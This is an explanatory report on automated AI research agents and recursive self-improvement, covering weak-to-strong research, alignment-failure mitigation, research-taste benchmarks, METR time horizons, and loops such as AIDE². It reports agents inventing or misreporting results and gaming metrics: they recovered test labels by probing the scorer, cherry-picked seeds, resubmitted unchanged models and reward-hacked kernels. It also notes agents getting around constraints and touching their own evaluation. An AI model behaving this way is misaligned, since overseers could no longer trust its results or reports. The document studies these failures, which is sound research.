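| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashed GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original authors had started with. Five times, a subagent (a copy working on part of the task) invented or misreported a result, but the coordinating agent had instructions to check the subagents' work and caught every case.

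The trouble began when early results were disappointing. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting such changes, instead of designing a stronger test or starting again. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

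Both agents asked AI reviewers for feedback. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools.

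The agents also managed their resources badly. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model calls. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both also lost track of their instructions and exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected the papers without review.

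People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the harness, give the agents an extra day (included in the six) and ask for a more readable draft. To check whether the harness had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a dataset with real changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still produced no new method.

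Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose a possible bias, since some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. On the other hand, the twelve collaborators they surveyed beforehand were too pessimistic about the engineering, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

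### An open problem with a score

Some open questions do have a numerical measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one such question from alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. To study this problem today, researchers have a weak model label the training data for a stronger one and look for methods that keep the stronger model from copying the weak one's mistakes.

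The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

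The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

This comparison favours the agents, because the people only tuned known methods, while the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked to the test that scored them. Trying the methods on other tasks is a stricter check. With new settings, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

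The agents worked faster and ended with a higher score when people gave each of them a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, most of the agents soon converged on a few ideas. But detailed workflows made the agents perform worse, because a fixed sequence of steps kept them from running a small test before a full experiment.

#### The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4

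Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment. It estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong on each example, uses this and the strong model's own leaning towards one answer or the other to correct the labels, and trains on them. It then repeats the estimate with the newly trained model.

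On Claude Sonnet 4 the gain was half a point, within the noise. The method needs the strong model to clearly prefer one answer before training, and on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between the letters A and B. Even so, the agents' method relied on a feature of their particular models and data, and their score didn't reward them for avoiding that.

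#### How the agents gamed the metric

The agents never saw the correct test labels, but some worked them out from the score. Each example had only two possible labels, so an agent could find the correct one by changing only its prediction for that example and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Agents used this method to recover the labels of the five examples they were least sure of.

Others tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so it could ignore the weak model. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

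### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied stricter rules in the next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), inventing facts, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

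Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on one GPU, and posted the results for the others to see. The harness scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, compared with 40% under an ordinary average. The harness also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

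The agents could not see the test questions and did not know that another held-out benchmark existed. The top method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

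Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, though a second attempt might have changed that. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat.

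Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Assigning different human ideas to the five agents made no difference, unlike in the weak-to-strong project. This may be because the shared literature survey gave every agent a range of starting points. The agents still mostly used known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

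A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the 39 became a reported result. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

Another experiment came closer to AI systems building their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, gave the model an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to reduce.

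### What the agents had to decide for themselves

| Project | How the question was set | How success was scored | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The system chose it within a workshop's theme | Blind reviewers | The theme, and the choice of ideas, experiments and drafts |
| Shadow evaluation | Researchers took it from their own unpublished paper | The same researchers' grades | The question, the budget and a request for a clearer draft |
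| Weak-to-strong researcher | The team chose a known open problem | Share of the performance gap recovered | The metric, data, earlier methods and starting directions |
| Ten alignment failures | The team named the behaviour to reduce | Several benchmarks, including a hidden one | The benchmarks, the models and the rules against cheating |

The agents did much better on the two projects with a numerical score, but part of the gap comes from what they were compared with. In the scored projects, they competed with results from a week of tuning or a few hours of thought. In the shadow evaluation, they had to match months of work by specialists, and a person with only six days might have failed too. The projects also used different models, and The AI Scientist's were the oldest.

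The score still made a practical difference, because an agent working on sycophancy found out within an hour whether its idea had failed and could move to another. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to work out for themselves whether a poor result meant a bad idea or a bad test, and they made their mistakes at this step. In the scored projects, people had done much of that work in advance by deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect designing good measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

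An accurate AI reviewer could in principle supply the missing score for open questions, and developers could train agents on its scores. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the agents' own reviewer kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection. But that reviewer never had a good paper to judge, so it may reject everything.

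## Abilities needed beyond coding: judgement, checking and long projects

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Getting from the intern to the researcher will take more than better coding, because someone who runs a research programme has to pick questions worth months of work, keep a project on course, notice when a result is wrong, remember what was learned from earlier attempts, and report what failed.

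### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of research judgement, telling which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why a system that does well on security benchmarks still fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

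The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest agents on other tests, scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so a score below chance may be bad luck. Fable's 60% could also be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would score nearly 60% on average. The stronger evidence of some judgement is that Fable did better the longer it reasoned. Its score rose from 48% to 60% in the standard test and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately.

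Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure at 77%. They took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who set the answer, then checked how often these scores favoured the same proposal as the answer. Agreement was 83% when one such researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, so the 77% applies only to clear cases.

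Even a perfect judge of expert opinion could not score 100%. Suppose each researcher picks the proposal that most experts would prefer with probability r, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both pick it or neither does:

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.77$$

This gives r ≈ 0.87. A model that always picked what most experts would prefer would therefore score about 87%, because in the remaining cases a single researcher's choice would differ from the majority's.

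#### Whether agreement with experts is the right standard

None of these proposals has been carried out, so nobody knows which would have led to good research. Baig and colleagues argue that predicting expert opinion is still useful, because a model that did it well could stand in for a colleague's feedback. However, experts can all be wrong, and a benchmark built from clear cases leaves out the contested ones, where good judgement matters most. In the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A better judge would avoid the misreadings, but the other two kinds of disagreement are normal among good researchers.

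A reader commenting on the post that announced *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The reader doubted that either the researchers or the models could form a considered opinion under these conditions.

The models' errors suggest that low scores reflect poor judgement rather than good but unusual taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which no kind of taste would explain. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. Fable got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points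 better on those 18 pairs.

Other standards have their own problems. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of a good project. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested giving a model a problem that researchers solved after the model's training ended, and comparing its proposal with the method that worked. This is probably the best of the three standards, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. But it is slow to apply to the newest models, and it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has tried.

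It isn't clear how models will acquire this judgement. Showing them examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. The models' explanations suggest this is because they often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on expert preferences would take far more data than exists, since ten researchers' work produced only 92 usable pairs.

### The time horizon

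METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task AI can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of software and research engineering tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each model, METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

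$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon measures how long a task takes humans, so the model may finish such a task much sooner.

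A horizon at a higher success rate is much shorter. For 80% success, $(t/h)^b$ has to equal one quarter, so

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/b}}$$

If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes half of the 27-hour tasks and three quarters of the nine-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is 6.75 hours, and its 99% horizon is 16 minutes. The curve slopes gently because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so a model completes some long tasks and fails some short ones.

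*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

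METR needed the new tasks because the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less, had become nearly too easy for the models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were that long, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long people would take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that measuring human times by having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

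#### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time holds up better than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

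Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement in the model, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a large improvement.

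A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart covers software engineering. OpenAI has since published estimates for its own researchers' tasks, in a November follow-up also titled *Research acceleration*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

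| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of METR's form drawn through the October figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These numbers are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the table. They are consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

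Some of that gap comes from how success is counted. If a researcher steps in to redirect an agent, the task no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have finished it. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, OpenAI's figures are more useful than METR's to a research manager deciding what to delegate for a day. They also show the limits of the research intern, which can do some tasks that take days but needs help with about two thirds of those that take four to eight hours.

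### Checking results, and work that nobody can score

A project much longer than an agent's horizon is still possible if the agent catches its own mistakes. Suppose a study has twenty stages, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and one undetected failure ruins the result. Without checks, the study produces a correct result about 1% of the time. If the agent detects half of the failures and repeats those stages until they pass, the figure rises to 9%. If it detects nine out of ten, the figure rises to 61%.

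Software offers plenty of such checks, and they explain much of why models are so good at it. Reinforcement learning needs a checker to score the model's attempts. If the checker is right with probability a, a good attempt earns the reward with probability a and a bad one with probability 1 − a. On average, the good attempt earns more by

$$a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

A test that is always right gives the full difference of 1. A judge who is right 77% of the time gives 0.54, and one who is right 60% of the time gives 0.2. More attempts can average out random errors, but they make consistent errors worse. If a judge overrates proposals that closely answer the question, a model trained on its scores would learn to write such proposals. Slow feedback on research directions is another handicap.

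Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

#### A growing chasm?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is the shadow evaluation, in which experts rejected both papers by AI agents. That shows a wide gap in mid-2026, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing.

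In one of METR's newer tasks, models design an evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

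Both views could be right, since models can improve at open-ended work while improving faster at checkable work. But METR measures checkable work in hours and open-ended work by its researchers' grades, so the two can't be compared directly to see whether the gap has grown. The evidence does show that models have improved at open-ended work. It is much weaker on whether they will soon reach the level of a good researcher, because moving from useless to borderline may be easier than moving from borderline to good.

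Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Engineers can test and time serving code, so agents should be good at writing it if ease of checking were what mattered. They may struggle because the code has to fit into a large, changing system, as the AI-written kernels in earlier production trials had to.

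Researchers are trying to extend training to open-ended work by using rubrics, lists of expert-written criteria that a model can apply to an answer. A rubric replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones. This should help where experts agree on what makes a good answer, but the 53% agreement among the TASTE researchers before discussion suggests that they often disagree about research ideas.

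### Memory and learning during a project

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns during a project has to be in its context, the text it can draw on at one time. A long project overflows the context, so the harness has to drop or shorten earlier material, and the agent relies on notes and files. The agents in the shadow evaluation lost track of their instructions over six days.

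The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules a player must work out by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses with the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in the other harness, which preserved its internal reasoning between steps and compressed long histories.

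The model could already work out the rules, and it failed in the standard harness mostly because it lost what it had worked out. This is encouraging for running agents on long projects, because a harness is easier to change than a model. However, people can't read the preserved reasoning as they can an agent's notes, which makes it harder to find out why a project went wrong.

Over a year, a researcher also learns more than an agent does by remembering the rules of one environment. Researchers learn which datasets are unreliable and which colleagues' results can be trusted, and they use that knowledge in their next project. The closest test of this kind of learning was the second stage of RSI Arena, where agents used votes on their first models to train better ones, but the extra training time may explain most of the gains.

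Developers could also train a model further on the records of its own projects. This would store the lessons in the model's parameters, where they would not take up context. But the records would need to be accurate, because the model would also learn any mistaken conclusions in them.

### Reporting what failed

Agents report invented results less often than the older AI Scientist did, at least when something checks their work. In the shadow evaluation, the coordinating agents caught every invented result because they had instructions to look for them. Unsupported conclusions were harder to stop. The agent working on TabPFN submitted its sweeping claim despite its own reviewer's objections.

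If reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for a finished paper or a high score, it gives the agent no incentive to report that an idea did not work. Developers could reward a correct report of failure as highly as a success, but only if they can tell whether the report is correct.

The best available test compares an agent's claims with the records of its work. In the audits that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes, access to those records made verdicts much more accurate, but nearly one in five was still wrong. A harness can help by keeping a log that the agent can't edit and by linking every number in a paper to the run that produced it. That would expose most invented numbers, but not the TabPFN agent's mistake, which took specialists who knew the question well to find.

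None of the current tests of these abilities lasts as long as a real research programme.

| Ability | Test | Result in 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Choosing between two safety proposals (TASTE) | 60% for the best model; newer models at or below chance | Researchers reach an estimated 77%, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked |
| Long projects | METR's 50% time horizon | Up to 27 hours on checkable tasks | At OpenAI, agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help |
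| Open-ended work | Designing evaluations for METR | Borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier | METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful |
| Memory | ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses | 62.7% with notes, 99.9% with preserved reasoning | No comparable test over months or from one project to the next |
| Reporting failures | Comparing claims with records of the work | Audits right 81.5% of the time | Records don't reveal a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence |

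## Research agents that rewrite their own code

AIDE, the tree-search agent from the start-up Weco AI, improves the programs people give it, but Weco's engineers have spent about two years improving its production version by hand. A harness is also a program, so an agent can edit and test one like any other code. The gains could be large, judging by how much changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

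Researchers have shown several times that agents can rewrite their own harnesses and get better at their tasks. For these gains to compound, the rewritten agents must also be better at rewriting agents, which is much harder to show.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the simplest systems of this kind. Their "improver" is a short program that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, they could run it on itself. To score an improver I, they had it work on a set of tasks D and averaged the results:

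$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u scores solutions to that task, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this average.

With GPT-4, scores rose over the first few rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. An improver developed on that puzzle also beat the original on five other kinds of problem. On one, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, scores fell. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver then ran the next round.

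STOP chooses improvers by how well they improve solutions to the tasks. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the best improver by this measure may not be the best at improving itself. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

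The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. At each step it picks a parent agent from an archive, and the parent studies logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system favours parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive, so it can return to a weak version that later proves useful.

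After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real issues in Python projects, up from 20%. It made practical changes to its code, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that editing an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should also be a better self-improver. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which supports their reasoning. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops this assumption and judges an agent's potential by the performance of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

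Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Much of the work it builds on improves other programs or models. In LLM-Squared (2024), a language model wrote a new algorithm for training models on preferences. ShinkaEvolve (2025) evolves programs using few attempts, and it produced a new penalty for balancing the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The laboratory aims to make self-improvement work with modest computing power, and eventually to have agents write and test the code of their own underlying models. Sakana also reports that some self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and that some agents found ways around their constraints.

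### The two loops of AIDE²

In September 2026 Weco applied the idea to AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites an inner one:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier inner agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one.
2. The new inner agent receives a set of AI research tasks. Each comes with a working program, a score that the agent can see, and a fixed budget in dollars for model calls and for running programs.
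3. The inner agent edits and tests the program until the money runs out, then submits one version.
4. The harness scores each submission on held-out data and averages the scores.
5. If the average beats the best so far, the outer agent works from the new version next. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.

The grade of an inner agent a is

$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks and $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the held-out scores of the programs that the agent submits for them. In practice the inner agent attempts each task several times, and the harness averages the attempts. The tasks involve training models, solving optimisation puzzles of the kind set in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more on a task.

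The first inner agent, AIDE-0, was a stripped-down version of AIDE running on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent, which did all the rewriting in the main run, was Weco's human-built production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. Because the improved agents did none of the rewriting, this run could show only that the loop produces better research agents.

### Eight days, 99 rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

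Part of the rise may be luck. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as normal variation between runs, and the seven accepted gains average only 0.011. The loop also accepts a winning rewrite without grading it again. But keeping the grade hidden from the inner agent did help, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran properly had beaten the best agent on the visible scores.

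Four outside benchmarks are a better test because they had no influence on the run. The table gives average scores and standard errors for the first agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest score) | MLE-bench (percentile, 0–1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-bench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
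| AIDE-47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE-85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

AIDE-85 clearly improved on AIDE-0 on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest puzzles, but the human-built agent did no better than AIDE-0 there. The lead is about one standard error on MLE-bench, and the two agents are level on FML-bench.

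The weather result is the most surprising because the loop had never used a task like it. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. AIDE-47 and AIDE-85 found the same family of changes in every run, while the other two agents each came close at most once. But this was only one task, with three runs per agent. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, so most of the gains that carried over to other tasks had come by step 47.

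#### What the accepted rewrites changed

AIDE-0 always worked on its highest-scoring program. AIDE-85 divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and usually picks the strategy j with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

This is a standard rule called UCB1, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the strategy's average score, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. After 40 tries, a strategy with an average of 0.7 over 20 tries has a value of 1.31, and one with an average of 0.5 over five tries has a value of 1.71, so the agent tries the less-tested strategy next. Every five steps, the agent also tries to improve its best program so far with a different strategy.

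Another change shortened the prompts. AIDE-0 included the full history of earlier programs and their output, while AIDE-85 includes a short summary. If at least 15% of its programs have failed, AIDE-85 also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, AIDE-85's prompts were typically about a seventh as long as AIDE-0's on MLE-bench and a fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more experiments.

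Some changes had little to do with research ability. One rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a program that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which program the agent chose. Another repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate but may account for part of the rise in the grade. It also shows that an inner agent's code could affect the evaluation, which the agent was not supposed to control.

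The outer agent also tried several well-known methods that lowered the grade, including separate populations of programs, contests judged by a language model, and majority voting. According to its own analyses, combining several model calls into one answer used money that would have paid for more search steps.

#### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also gave the agents kernels to speed up, then put the results into programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or kept less than half of that speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE-0 to 39% for AIDE-47 and 32% for AIDE-85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

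With only 38 cases, these rates amount to about 21, 15 and 12 cases, so AIDE-85's advantage over the human-built agent is only three cases. The fall from AIDE-0 is larger. One possible cause is an instruction that AIDE-85 adds whenever it asks for code, a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. Nobody has tested that instruction separately.

### Does the improved agent make better improvements?

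To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test. AIDE-47 was the outer agent in three 50-step runs, and the human-built agent was the outer agent in three others. All six runs started with AIDE-47 as the inner agent, so any consistent difference would come from the outer agent.

The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE-47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE-47's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's runs. AIDE-47 may be faster, but each agent had only three runs, and the results varied too much to be sure.

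Noise builds up because there are two loops. An inner agent's search goes differently each time, so its grade varies. If a poor rewrite gets a lucky grade, the outer agent builds on it, and the rest of the run takes a different course. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and the true difference between two outer agents is d. For d to equal two standard errors, the number of runs needed for each agent is

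$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

If s were 0.01 and d were 0.005, each agent would need 32 runs. At the pace of the original run, 50 steps take about four days, so the 64 runs for both agents would take about 256 days of running time. Testing the final agents on outside benchmarks would take more time.

The design may also have hidden a difference. The original run and both sets of test runs ended near 0.78, which may be close to the limit for these tasks with this model. If so, speed is a better measure than the final grade. The test also didn't include AIDE-0 as an outer agent. The human-built agent is a strong baseline, and if AIDE-0 would have done much worse, matching the human-built agent would mean that the loop had produced a better improver.

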